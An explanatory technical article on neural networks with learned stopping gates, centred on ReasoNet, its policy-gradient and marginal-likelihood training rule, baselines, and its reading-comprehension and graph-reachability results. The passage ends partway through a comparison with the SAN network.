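# ReasoNet and other neural networks that learn when to stop computing

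## Why stopping is hard to train, and how a policy gradient does it

A neural network usually does the same amount of computation on every input. An image classifier with fifty layers runs all fifty, whether the picture shows a blank wall or a crowded street. Some networks instead repeat a single step, such as reading a stored document, looking at part of an image or applying one block of layers, and stop after a number of steps that depends on the input. A small component, trained with the rest of the network, controls when to stop. *ReasoNet* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2016) presented an early example, a network for reading comprehension. Researchers have built such networks partly to save computation on easy inputs and partly to get hard ones right.

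Engineers train almost all neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how a small change in each internal weight would change that error. This is hard to apply to stopping, because a yes-or-no decision can't change by a small amount. Shen and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Several later systems did the same.

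### Why some inputs need more steps

A common illustration and test is following links in a graph, which is a set of points with links between some pairs of them. The task is to say whether one can travel from point A to point B. Suppose each step of computation follows one link. Two steps are enough if B is two links from A, but they leave the network with no basis for an answer if B is nine links away. The question looks the same in both cases, and the network can find the distance only by searching, so it has to decide when to stop during the computation.

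A network with a fixed number of layers can trace connections only up to a fixed distance. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact limit for a simplified transformer. (The transformer is the design behind current language models; its layers use "attention" to let each part of the input draw on every other part.) With L layers, the network can correctly tell which points are connected in every graph whose connected points are at most 3ᴸ links apart. It can no longer do so at 3ᴸ + 1, at least with the non-negative weights that the proof assumes. The limit triples with each layer because one attention layer in effect joins three stretches of known path end to end. It is therefore 9 links for two layers and 27 for three, and the networks trained on random graphs were reliable only up to those distances. When pairs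 beyond the limit were common in training, the networks learned the shortcut of guessing that two points are connected if both have many links.

Adding a fixed number of layers raises the limit on graph size but doesn't remove it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that, if common conjectures in complexity theory hold, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem for graphs of every size, but one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can. The construction uses 18 layers, plus two more each time the input doubles in length.

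A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can use more depth on some inputs than on others without adding weights. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these networks on chains of facts stored in their weights, where the answer to each fact is the starting point for the next. One network, which always ran six loops in training, reached 80% accuracy after four loops on six-link chains and after six loops on twelve-link chains. The other, which was trained with varying numbers of loops and on longer chains, reached 80% after two loops on six-link chains and five on twelve-link chains.

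Longer chains took more loops, but not one loop per link. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, saw a similar irregularity in networks that had learned to walk eight links through a graph. The network's intermediate answer advanced by about one point per loop in one walk and about two in another. Even a designer who knew the length of every path would not know how many loops a particular network needed, which is a fair argument for having the network learn the number.

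Stopping at the right time can improve accuracy as well as save computation, because some networks start making errors when they run too long. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a looped attention block for three loops on paths of four points, then ran it on two separate paths of sixteen. At six loops it recovered every connection. With fewer loops it missed real connections, and with more it reported connections between the two paths. Training had left a small bias in the block, so each loop weakened the graph's signal relative to a uniform background that treats every pair alike. After enough loops, unconnected pairs crossed the threshold for a "yes". Wu and colleagues' networks kept the same answer when they ran longer, so overshooting is not inevitable.

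### The gate and the stopping distribution

The component that controls stopping is the stopping gate. Authors also call it a termination gate, a halting unit or a stopping head. After step k it takes in the network's current state and outputs a number gₖ between 0 and 1: the probability of stopping there, given that the network has not stopped earlier. Usually the gate first computes an unbounded number zₖ, the logit, and squeezes it into that range with the logistic function, gₖ = 1/(1 + e^(−zₖ)). A random draw then settles the matter. To end at step k the network must have continued at every earlier step, so the probability of ending there is

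pₖ = gₖ × (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂) × … × (1 − gₖ₋₁).

These probabilities make up the stopping distribution. Designers also set a maximum depth at which the network has to stop. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) assigns all the remaining probability to that last step.

Suppose a network can take at most three steps, and for some input its gate outputs 0.2 after step 1 and 0.5 after step 2. The network stops at step 1 with probability 0.2, at step 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at step 3 with the remaining 0.4. On average it takes 2.2 steps. If its answer is wrong at step 1 and right at steps 2 and 3, perhaps because the points in question are two links apart, it answers correctly 80% of the time. Ideally it would always stop at step 2, which requires a first gate output close to 0 and a second close to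 1.

### Why backpropagation cannot pass through the stop

A computer makes the random draw by picking a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and stopping if that number is below the gate's output. Suppose the number at step 1 is 0.7 and g₁ is 0.2. The network continues, as it would if g₁ were 0.21 or 0.3. The final answer stays the same, so backpropagation calculates a slope of zero. The outcome can change only when g₁ rises past 0.7, where it jumps and has no slope. But the chance of a right answer in this example is 1 − g₁, which falls smoothly as g₁ rises, so the average over many runs has a nonzero slope.

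Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for a random yes-or-no unit, knowing how the result changes with the unit's output is not generally enough to work out how the average result changes with the unit's probability. Backpropagation does work through a draw from a normal distribution, because the draw equals the mean plus the standard deviation times a standard normal random number, which is a smooth formula. The decision to stop is a yes-or-no draw, so it can't be written as a smooth formula in this way.

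Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, compared several ways around this problem for networks that switch off parts of themselves. One, the straight-through estimator, which they describe as a heuristic, copies the gradient across the random draw as if the draw were not there. Stopping adds another difficulty, because a run that ends at step 1 never computes the answer at step 2, so the two answers can't be compared.

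### The policy gradient

Williams's method, REINFORCE, works on the average directly. Write rₖ for the reward for stopping at step k. The expected reward is

J = Σₖ pₖ rₖ.

Only the probabilities depend on the gate's weights, so the gradient (written ∇, the list of slopes with respect to those weights) is

∇J = Σₖ rₖ ∇pₖ.

From calculus, ∇pₖ = pₖ ∇log pₖ. Substituting gives

∇J = Σₖ pₖ rₖ ∇log pₖ.

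The right-hand side is now an average over the stopping distribution, so a single run can estimate it. We run the network until it stops, then multiply the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of stopping at that step. We don't have to differentiate the reward or run the steps that the network skipped. The method is called a policy gradient because a rule for choosing actions is called a "policy" in reinforcement learning. Ordinary backpropagation from the step where the network stopped can still train the weights that produce the answer.

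The log-probability of a stop is a sum with one term for each gate output along the way, and its slope in each logit is simple. It is 1 − g at the step where the network stopped, −g at each step where it continued, and 0 at steps it never reached. A forced stop adds no term. For the three-step example, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this gives:

| Stop at | Probability | Reward | Slope in first logit | Slope in second logit |
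|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Step 3 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Multiplying along each row and adding the products gives an expected gradient on the first logit of 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.16. This is negative, so training lowers the first gate output and the network stops less often at step 1, as it should. The expected gradient on the second logit is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0. Differentiating the expected reward, 1 − g₁, confirms both figures. Its slope in the first logit is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16, and its slope in the second is 0 because the expected reward does not depend on g₂.

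With so few steps, one could also run all of them every time and compute the average exactly. Adaptive Computation Time and *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) take this approach, averaging outputs or errors over the steps instead of using a sampled reward.

### Putting a price on steps

If the reward is for correctness alone, stopping at step 2 is rewarded the same as stopping at step 3, so the average update to the second logit is zero. The network learns to avoid stopping too early, but it learns to avoid stopping late only if the extra steps damage the answer.

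The usual remedy is a compute penalty, which reduces the reward for every step taken. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the three rewards become −0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. The expected gradient is now −0.136 on the first logit and +0.02 on the second. Training therefore raises the second gate output, making the network more likely to stop at step 2 than continue to step 3. The gradient on the second logit is only about a seventh the size of the gradient on the first, which the penalty has also weakened because it favours stopping early whether the answer is right or wrong. With these gate outputs, a penalty above two-thirds of a point per step makes the gradient on the first logit positive, and training drives the network towards a quick wrong answer. The designer has to choose how much accuracy to trade for time when setting the penalty, because the derivation doesn't determine it.

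A designer can add a penalty on the number of steps directly to the training loss instead of including it in the sampled reward. The expected number of steps, Σₖ k pₖ, is a smooth function of the gate outputs, so the designer can differentiate it exactly, as Banino and colleagues note. This removes the noise from the penalty, but the reward for correctness is still noisy.

### Noise, and what a baseline does about it

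A gradient estimate from a single run is right on average but may be far off in any one run. When the reward depends only on correctness, the true gradient on the second logit is 0, yet every run that gets past step 1 yields either +0.5 or −0.5, so the gate moves in a random direction. Banino and colleagues object to REINFORCE because its gradients have high variance, and training needs large batches of examples to average out the noise.

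The standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline b from the reward and use (r − b) ∇log p. The average stays the same, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

Σₖ pₖ b ∇log pₖ = b ∇(Σₖ pₖ) = b ∇1 = 0.

Williams proved that this holds for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled choice. Most practitioners use the average reward as the baseline, so a result counts as good only if its reward is above average.

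In the example, using the average reward of 0.8 as the baseline increases the variance of the gradient estimate for the first logit. Without a baseline, the estimate is 0 when the network stops at step 1 and −0.2 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.0064. With a baseline of 0.8, the estimate is −0.64 for the one run in five that stops at step 1 and −0.04 for the others. The variance rises to 0.0576, nine times as much. With a baseline of 0.2, the estimate would be −0.16 on every run, so the variance would be zero.

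This follows from the formula for the minimum-variance baseline, which Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Beyond variance reduction*. This baseline is an average of the rewards, each weighted by its outcome's probability times the squared size of the outcome's log-probability gradient. A stop at step 1 is rare, but the square of its slope, 0.8, is sixteen times the square of the other choice's slope, −0.2, so its reward of zero lowers the best baseline considerably. For a two-way choice with rewards of 1 and 0, the best baseline is one minus the probability of the good choice, which here is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

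A real network uses one baseline for all its gates, and on the second logit the average reward does very well:

| Baseline | Variance, first logit | Variance, second logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0064 | 0.2 | 0.2064 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 0.8 (average reward) | 0.0576 | 0.008 | 0.0656 |

The average reward cuts the total variance across both logits by about two-thirds. The best single value for the pair is about 0.64, which would bring the total down to 0.057. The average reward is therefore a rule of thumb that often works well but can increase the variance for a particular gate. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that the expected reward is popular in current reinforcement learning for language models because it is easy to estimate, not because it is optimal.

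The baseline also depends on which rewards are averaged. Language-model developers typically sample a handful of answers to each question, often 16 or fewer, and use either the average reward for that question or the average over the whole batch of questions. The per-question average is noisy because it rests on few samples, while the batch average is steadier but wrong for unusually easy or hard questions. The same choice arises when training a network to stop. If an input is so easy that every step gives the right answer, the true gradient is zero. A baseline of 1 then makes every estimate exactly zero, whereas a batch average of 0.5 makes the estimates vary around zero. Zeng and colleagues blend the two averages, giving more weight to the batch average when the samples are noisy and to the per-question average when questions differ a lot. They exclude each reward from its own baseline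 to keep the estimate unbiased. On mathematical reasoning tasks, the blend gave less noisy gradients and better results than the per-question average.

Low variance does not guarantee a good outcome either. Chung and colleagues constructed a choice between three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. With the minimum-variance baseline, training could settle permanently on the second-best option, while a different baseline with higher variance always led to the best. If the baseline is lower than the reward of a mediocre option, each try of that option makes it more likely to be chosen again, and the better one may never be tried enough. Their proof concerns natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates and takes very large steps after rare choices, so it does not apply directly to plain REINFORCE. Williams reported a milder problem with plain REINFORCE in 1992. His algorithms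 had a small but real chance of settling on an inferior choice, and were generally very slow even when they succeeded. They were slowest on tasks with several decisions before a single reward, because the method spreads credit evenly over all of them. Training a stopping gate is such a task, since every decision to continue and the final decision to stop share one reward.

Two questions therefore apply to any network that learns when to stop. The first is whether training is stable, meaning that the gate settles, and does so in much the same place when researchers repeat the run from a different random start. The second is why the network uses few steps, if it does. This may be because training penalizes computation, or because extra steps make the answer worse on that task. Some designers never sought to reduce the number of steps, and Kuo and colleagues state that their learned stopping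 rule is not meant to save computation.

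## ReasoNet: deciding when to stop reading

Shen and colleagues built ReasoNet at Microsoft Research in 2016. Most reading comprehension networks at the time read a document once, or a fixed number of times, before answering. ReasoNet could read it repeatedly, up to a set maximum, and a stopping gate could end the process after any pass. Large language models have since replaced networks of this kind, but later researchers reused the gate and its training method.

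### What the network does at each step

Before the first step, two recurrent networks go through the document word by word, one forwards and one backwards, each carrying a summary of what it has passed. Together they produce one vector per word, which reflects the word's context. These vectors are the memory. A separate vector, the internal state, starts as an encoding of the question. The network then proceeds as follows:

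1. The stopping gate computes a probability from the current state, and a random draw decides whether to stop.
2. If the draw is a stop, the answer module produces an answer from the current state, and the run ends.
3. Otherwise the network reads the memory. It compares the state with every memory vector, converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors.
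4. A third recurrent network combines this average with the old state to give a new state.
5. If the network has now reached the maximum depth, it answers without consulting the gate. If not, it returns to the first item.

At each step, the gate comes before the memory read, so a run that stops at step 1 has not updated its state, and a run that stops at step 5 has read the memory four times. On news articles, the answer module compares the state with the words of the document, so even an answer at step 1 draws on the text. Shen and colleagues note that an earlier system, the attention-sum reader, amounts to ReasoNet with a maximum depth of 1.

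The phrase "learning to stop reading" in the paper's title is slightly imprecise, because the first two recurrent networks read every word, about 760 in an average CNN article, before the gate first operates. Stopping early saves only the later memory reads and state updates, which take little compute by comparison.

### A stopping distribution from a CNN article

One test set consists of CNN news articles. Each question is a sentence with a name removed, and the network has to choose the missing name from those in the article, about 26 on average. Neutral labels replace the names, and Shen and colleagues reshuffled the labels during training so that the network could not rely on what it had learned about a particular person or place.

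In their worked example, the article describes a fatal crash during a sports-car ride, and the question asks for the name of the passenger who died. The maximum depth is 5, and the gate outputs at the first three steps are 0.0011, 0.5747 and 0.9178. Multiplying each by the probability of getting that far gives the stopping distribution:

| Step | Gate output | Probability of stopping there | Score of the right name |
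|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.1% | 0.492 |
| 2 | 0.5747 | 57.4% | 0.549 |
| 3 | 0.9178 | 39.0% | 0.558 |
| 4 or 5 | | 3.5% | |

The gate output is highest at step 3, but the network is more likely to stop at step 2 because only 42% of runs reach step 3. At step 1, the network's attention is mostly on the wrong names and the gate output is close to zero. The last column shows the right name's score, which is the total attention on that name. The score rises noticeably between steps 1 and 2, and by less than one percentage point between steps 2 and 3.

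### Rewards and baselines

A complete run, which Shen and colleagues call an episode, consists of a stopping step and an answer. Its reward depends only on the answer, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They first considered REINFORCE with a common baseline, a moving average of past rewards across all training examples, and found that training converged slowly. They attributed this to the global average ignoring differences between examples, which can vary greatly in difficulty and in the step at which the network stops.

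As written, their formulas use a separate average reward as the baseline for each stopping step. This may cause a further problem, because the stopping step is part of the sampled choice, and a baseline that depends on it can bias the gradient estimate. Suppose the average reward across the training set is 0.5 for stopping at step 1 and 0.9 for stopping at step 2. For one particular input, the answer is right with probability 0.6 at step 1 and 0.9 at step 2. After subtracting the averages, the expected score is +0.1 for step 1 and 0 for step 2, so the expected update pushes the gate towards step 1, where the answer is less likely to be right. More samples would not remove this bias.

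Shen and colleagues replaced the global averages with a separate baseline b for each training example. This baseline is the average reward over every possible episode for that example, weighted by the episodes' probabilities. They named the method Contrastive Reward because subtracting the baseline makes the rewards for each example average to zero.

The network can compute this average exactly. With a maximum depth of 5 and 26 candidate names there are only about 130 episodes, and a single pass through all five steps gives the probability of each. The training rule therefore adds up the contributions of all the episodes instead of sampling one:

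update = Σ π (r − b) ∇log π,

where π is the probability of an episode, r is its reward, and the sum runs over all stopping steps and all answers. This is a large departure from ordinary REINFORCE, because in training ReasoNet always runs to the maximum depth. It makes random draws only when it answers questions afterwards.

Once the sum covers every episode, subtracting b has no effect. The probabilities add up to 1, so the term containing b is exactly zero in every update, not just on average. The baseline matters only because Shen and colleagues replaced (r − b) with (r/b − 1) in their experiments, which they found made training converge faster.

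### What the final rule optimizes

Shen and colleagues present the division by b as an empirical improvement. It also has a simple interpretation, which follows from their formulas although they do not derive it. Write pₖ for the probability of stopping at step k, as before, and qₖ for the probability that the answer module gives to the right answer at that step. Only right answers earn a reward, so the average reward for an example is

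J = Σₖ pₖ qₖ,

and b is equal to J. The rule treats b as a fixed number, so the update splits into two parts:

Σ π (r/b − 1) ∇log π = (1/J) Σ π r ∇log π − Σ π ∇log π.

The first sum on the right is the policy gradient, ∇J. The second is zero, again because the probabilities add up to 1. What remains is

∇J / J = ∇log J = ∇log(Σₖ pₖ qₖ).

ReasoNet's training rule raises the logarithm of J, the total probability of a right answer across all possible stopping steps. Ordinary supervised training of a classifier also maximizes the log-probability of the right answer. ReasoNet adds only a hidden variable, the stopping step, and J sums over its possible values. Statisticians call J a marginal likelihood.

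*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same relationship for networks that translate instructions into short programs. If the reward is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, an example's expected reward equals its marginal likelihood. Reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of these values over the training set, whereas maximum likelihood maximizes their product, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. ReasoNet's first formula, with (r − b), belongs to reinforcement learning, and its final formula belongs to maximum likelihood.

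The term "reinforcement learning" therefore fits how Shen and colleagues derived the rule better than it fits the rule itself. Training involves no sampled actions or exploration. The sum Σₖ pₖ qₖ is a smooth function of every gate output and every answer, so backpropagation can be applied to it directly. Three of ReasoNet's four authors and a colleague made this explicit in a follow-up, *Link Prediction using Embedded Knowledge Graphs* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which used the same kind of gate in a network that fills in missing facts in a database. They wrote the expected reward as a sum over stopping steps, without the logarithm, and updated all the weights by backpropagation, but still described the objective as "motivated by the REINFORCE algorithm".

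Enumeration also removes the noise that policy gradients usually have. Take the three-step example from the previous section, where the gate outputs are 0.2 and 0.5 and the answer is wrong only at step 1. J is 0.8 and the gradient of J on the first logit is −0.16, so ReasoNet's rule gives −0.16/0.8 = −0.2 every time. The choice of training examples for each batch still introduces some randomness, as in any supervised training, but the random stop adds none. ReasoNet's stable training is therefore weak evidence that sampled policy gradients train stopping gates well. Kuo and colleagues instead sample a single depth for each training input and compute the error only at that depth.

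The drawback is that the network must run every step on every training example. This was practical for ReasoNet because each step took little computation and the maximum depth was 5 to 25 steps. It would be much less attractive if each step were a pass through a large block of layers, or if the network had to choose among very many combinations of actions.

### Why dividing by the baseline might help

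Dividing by b gives hard questions more influence on the weights. If the network answers one question correctly with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, the rule multiplies the first question's gradient by 10 and the second's by about 1.1. Multiplying every gradient by the same factor would probably have mattered less, since Shen and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that largely cancels changes in overall scale.

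Ten years later, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposed a closely related formula for language models. For each problem, it divides (r − average reward) by the average reward, which is algebraically the same as r/b − 1. The difference is that the average comes from a sample, because a language model can produce too many answers to enumerate. With few samples the method only approximates the gradient of the log-probability, and a problem on which every sampled answer fails contributes nothing.

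One experiment in this work is relevant to ReasoNet's faster convergence. The researchers trained an image classifier from low initial accuracy with several methods, including exact maximum likelihood, REINFORCE with a standard baseline, and their own rule. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of samples per image. The new rule used the same kind of samples and came close to exact maximum likelihood once there were enough of them. Evidently, the weighting of examples alone can make a large difference. The benefit may have been smaller for ReasoNet because its initial accuracy was not as low. A random guess is right about 4% of the time among 26 names and half the time on a yes-or-no question.

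The logarithm does not correct a similar imbalance among the steps within one example. Expanding the gradient gives

∇log J = Σₖ wₖ (∇log pₖ + ∇log qₖ), with wₖ = pₖ qₖ / J.

The weight wₖ is the probability that the network stopped at step k, given that its answer was right. If the gate makes stopping at step 8 a hundred times less likely than stopping at step 2, and the two answers are equally good, the answer at step 8 receives a hundredth as much training signal as the answer at step 2. Guu and colleagues point out the same problem with programs, where a wrong program that happens to produce the right answer can keep most of the gradient because it was already more probable. A stopping gate trained this way could therefore settle on a depth because that depth was already more probable, even without sampling noise.

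### Results on reading comprehension

ReasoNet chose the right name for 74.7% of the CNN test questions and 76.6% of those in a similar set from the *Daily Mail*. Both were the best results for a single network in Shen and colleagues' comparison, but the CNN lead is less convincing. The next best system scored 74.4% on CNN, a difference of about ten of the 3,198 test questions, which chance could easily produce. Three earlier systems also did slightly better than ReasoNet on the separate validation questions. On the *Daily Mail* set, ReasoNet led by 0.8 points over more than 53,000 questions, a lead unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions.

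They also tested ReasoNet on SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is a stretch of the text. It gave exactly the right words for 69.1% of the questions. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 78.9%. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2017) quote human scores of 82.3% and 91.2% on these two measures in *An Empirical Analysis of Multiple-Turn Reasoning Strategies in Reading Comprehension Tasks*.

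None of these scores isolates the effect of the stopping gate. ReasoNet clearly beat the attention-sum reader, which corresponds to a maximum depth of 1 and scored 69.5% on CNN and 73.9% on the *Daily Mail* questions. But a different team built and tuned that system, and any gain from ReasoNet's extra steps could have come from taking several steps rather than from choosing how many. Separating these two effects requires a fixed-depth control, which the 2017 analysis by Shen and colleagues later provided for SQuAD.

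### The Graph Reachability dataset

Shen and colleagues did run such a control on an artificial task. Other researchers had shown that fairly simple networks could answer many of the news questions without several rounds of reading, so Shen's team built a dataset that requires long chains of inference. Each example lists the one-way links of a random graph as text, such as "0 -> 17", and asks whether one point leads to another. The 500,000 small graphs have 9 points and 16 random links, and the 500,000 large ones have 18 points and 32 links, minus any duplicates.

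The answer is no for 49% of the questions on the large test graphs. Another 25% have a shortest path of one to three links, 22% have one of four to six, and 3.5% have one of seven to thirteen. ReasoNet had a maximum depth of 15 on small graphs and 25 on large ones. Its fixed-depth control had no gate and always answered at the last step, and a third version could read memory only once.

| Version | Accuracy, small graphs | Accuracy, large graphs | Epochs to converge, small / large |
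|---|---|---|---|
| One memory read | 89.61% | 76.07% | |
| Always answers at the last step | 100% | 78.95% | about 40 / 70 |
| Learned stopping | 100% | 98.21% | 20 / 40 |

On small graphs, the gate did not change the final accuracy but halved the training time. On large graphs, it raised accuracy by 19 points and cut the number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

ReasoNet tended to take more steps on harder questions, where the shortest path was longer. In one large graph, Shen and colleagues asked whether point 10 leads to point 17. The network's attention began at point 17 and moved backwards along the links, reaching point 10 at step 9, and the network stopped at step 10 with a yes. In the graph they print for this question, the shortest path runs through points 6, 5 and 0 and has only four links, well below the ten steps the network took.

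In another graph, the question was whether point 4 leads to point 9. No link ends at point 9, so a backward search fails immediately, and the network stopped at step 2 and answered no. Its answer at step 1 was already a confident no, even though, according to the algorithm, its state then contained only the question. The gate output at that step was 0.000014. Because the network almost never stopped there, the training rule would have given that answer almost no weight, so its confidence probably means little.

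### No price on steps

ReasoNet's reward doesn't penalize computation, so training discourages stopping late only if the extra steps make the answer worse. If continuing improves the answer even slightly, training lowers the gate's output.

Suppose the CNN article above were a training example and the scores at steps 4 and 5 were the same as at step 3. Continuing past step 2 would raise the probability of a right answer from 0.549 to 0.558. The update would therefore push the network to continue, even though the gain is less than one percentage point.

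This helps to explain why about 70% of the CNN inputs ran to the maximum of five steps. The worked example, with its 96% chance of stopping by step 3, is therefore rather unrepresentative. If all the other inputs had stopped at step 1, the average would have been 3.8 steps, and if they had all stopped at step 4, it would have been 4.7. The gate therefore saved between 6% and 24% of the steps, and a smaller share of the total work once the initial pass through the document is included.

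About 16% of the small graphs and 35% of the large ones ran to the maximum number of steps. For large graphs, the maximum was 25, almost twice the length of the longest shortest path in the data. Some of these runs may have continued because nothing discouraged extra steps. *MEMO* (2020), which describes a later memory network, distinguishes its method from earlier work, including ReasoNet, by an added term that reduces the expected number of steps.

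The stopping step followed the path length even though extra steps carried no penalty, possibly because of how the gate starts out. A logistic gate with small initial weights outputs about 0.5, so an untrained network usually stops early. Training then lowers the gate's output wherever more steps would improve the answer, but there is no pressure to lower it further once they would not. Easy inputs could therefore keep their early stops.

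### Where the gain on large graphs came from

The 19-point gain cannot be attributed to adaptive stopping alone, because the gate changed two things. It let the network answer at different depths, and it determined which answers received a training signal. ReasoNet learned from its answers at every step, weighted by wₖ, while the control learned only from its answer at step 25. In the control, any correction to an early memory read had to pass back through more than twenty state updates, and such signals often fade or become erratic.

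With gate outputs of 0.5, half of the stopping probability is on step 1, a quarter is on step 2, and the chance of reaching step 25 is about one in 17 million. ReasoNet would therefore begin training as a very shallow network. An answer at step 1 can't be better than a guess on this task, because the state contains only the question, so training would lower the first gate output and shift probability to steps 2 and 3. As the short searches improved, the gates could shift probability to later steps. This would act as a curriculum, with the network learning easy cases before hard ones, and would be useful even if the trained network never stopped early.

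Several of the results favour this explanation. The control was only three points better than the version with one memory read, which suggests that it had hardly learned to use its extra steps. Long paths can't account for its failures, since it was wrong on 21% of the questions and only 3.5% had shortest paths of seven links or more. On small graphs it took twice as long to learn but reached 100%, so a network of this design can find an answer and preserve it through the remaining steps.

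ReasoNet was wrong on 1.79% of the large-graph questions. Even if all those errors fell within the 35% of inputs that ran to the maximum of 25 steps, it would have been right on about 95% of those inputs. The control also answered at step 25 and had the same components except for the gate. The two accuracies are not strictly comparable, because the inputs that reached step 25 were not a random selection. But ReasoNet evidently could give good answers at step 25, and early stopping can't explain its accuracy on those inputs.

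A cleaner test would train the network without a learned gate, using fixed loss weights for its answers at many depths, and then have it answer at the last step. The training signal would explain the gain if this network also reached 98%, whereas the learned choice of depth would matter more if it stayed near 79%. Shen and colleagues' three versions do not include this test. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) addresses the same problem in looped transformers, where a learned gate also selects the exit and weights the training losses. The paper separates these two roles by using fixed loss weights across depths.

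## ReasoNet's successors: adaptive against fixed numbers of steps

In 2017 Shen and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive numbers of steps, a control missing from the original ReasoNet results on news and Wikipedia questions. They built three versions of an improved network, ReasoNet++. One always answered after one step, one always after five, and one had a stopping gate that let it answer at any step up to the fifth. The gated version used ReasoNet's training rule, again with no penalty for extra computation. All three encoded the text in the same way.

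### One step, five steps or a learned number

The team tested the versions on SQuAD and on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 real queries to the Bing search engine. Each query comes with up to about ten passages from web pages and an answer that a human judge wrote freely. ReasoNet++ can only copy a stretch of a passage, so two measures of word overlap, BLEU and ROUGE-L, compare its answer with the judge's. On the development questions, which the team held back from training, the scores were as follows:

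| Version | SQuAD exact match | SQuAD F1 | MS MARCO BLEU | MS MARCO ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 67.8 | 76.7 | 33.65 | 36.54 |
| Always five steps | 70.1 | 78.9 | 34.93 | 36.67 |
| Learned stopping, at most five | 70.8 | 79.4 | 38.62 | 38.01 |

On SQuAD, most of the improvement came from taking more steps. Going from one step to five added 2.3 points of exact match, and learning the number of steps added another 0.7. Shen and colleagues give only one score per version, so the 0.7-point gain could partly reflect a lucky training run. It is also smaller than the 0.9 points gained from a routine change to the input, adding information about the letters within each word.

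Extra steps can help, as with one SQuAD question about how to avoid problems when working out the forces on an object. At step 1 the network picked a phrase about two forces acting on the same object, which resembles the question but does not answer it. By step 3 it had switched to the clause about needing to know the size and direction of both forces.

The pattern on MS MARCO was the opposite. Five fixed steps raised BLEU by 1.28 points and barely raised ROUGE-L, while learned stopping raised BLEU by a further 3.69 points and ROUGE-L by a further 1.34. Nearly all of these gains came from longer answers, and the three versions barely differed on answers of up to four words. Shen and colleagues suggest that extra steps can help more on questions with long answers because those questions are harder.

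Another possible explanation, which the team did not test, is that the gated version produced probabilities that were easier to compare across passages, even if it read each passage no better. ReasoNet++ extracts an answer from each passage, multiplies the answer's probability by a relevance score from a separate ranking model, and outputs the answer with the highest product. An MS MARCO score depends heavily on choosing the right passage. With a perfect choice, ReasoNet++ would have scored about 63 on both measures instead of 38.

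As on the large graphs, the gated version also learned from its answers at earlier steps. Its lead over the five-step version could therefore come from this extra training signal rather than from choosing the number of steps.

### How many steps the gate used

On SQuAD, ReasoNet++ stopped most often at step 4 or 5 and almost never at step 1 or 2. Shen and colleagues plotted the first and last words of the answer separately. For about 20% of the questions, the network settled on the first word by step 3 but on the last word only at step 4 or 5.

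They note that this explains why the gated and five-step versions scored so similarly. It also means that the gate saved little computation, since stopping at step 4 instead of step 5 saves only a fifth of the steps and none of the initial encoding. The one-step version used far fewer steps but scored 3 points lower, so on this network it was better not to stop early.

In *Dynamic Fusion Networks for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied ReasoNet's gate and training rule to RACE, a set of nearly 98,000 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Their network also chose among three ways of comparing the question, the candidate answers and the passage. It usually took no further steps after this comparison when the question contained a blank to fill in, but it took the maximum of five steps about three-quarters of the time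 when the question contained "not" or "except", as in "which of the following is not true".

The number of steps clearly depended on the type of question, but it is uncertain whether varying it improved accuracy. Removing repeated reading altogether lowered test accuracy from 50.6% to 49.4%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues did not test a version with a fixed number of steps, so even a significant drop would have shown only that repeated reading helps.

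### Averaging the steps instead of choosing one

Soon afterwards, the four researchers behind ReasoNet++ dropped the gate. Their *Stochastic Answer Networks for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) presented a network, SAN, that always takes the same number of steps, normally five. At each step, SAN gives every word in the passage one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last. It then averages these probabilities over all the steps and uses the averages to choose its answer.

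During training, SAN drops each step's prediction with probability 0.4, always keeping at least one, and averages the rest. The network still computes every step. Liu and colleagues call the method stochastic prediction dropout, after dropout, the common technique of randomly switching off units in a network so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them.

SAN is closer to ReasoNet than it may appear. Write qₖ for the probability that step k gives to the right word. ReasoNet's rule raises log(Σₖ pₖ qₖ), where the gate supplies the stopping probabilities pₖ. Training SAN on the log-probability of the right word, the usual objective for such a network, raises

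log((1/n) Σₖ qₖ),

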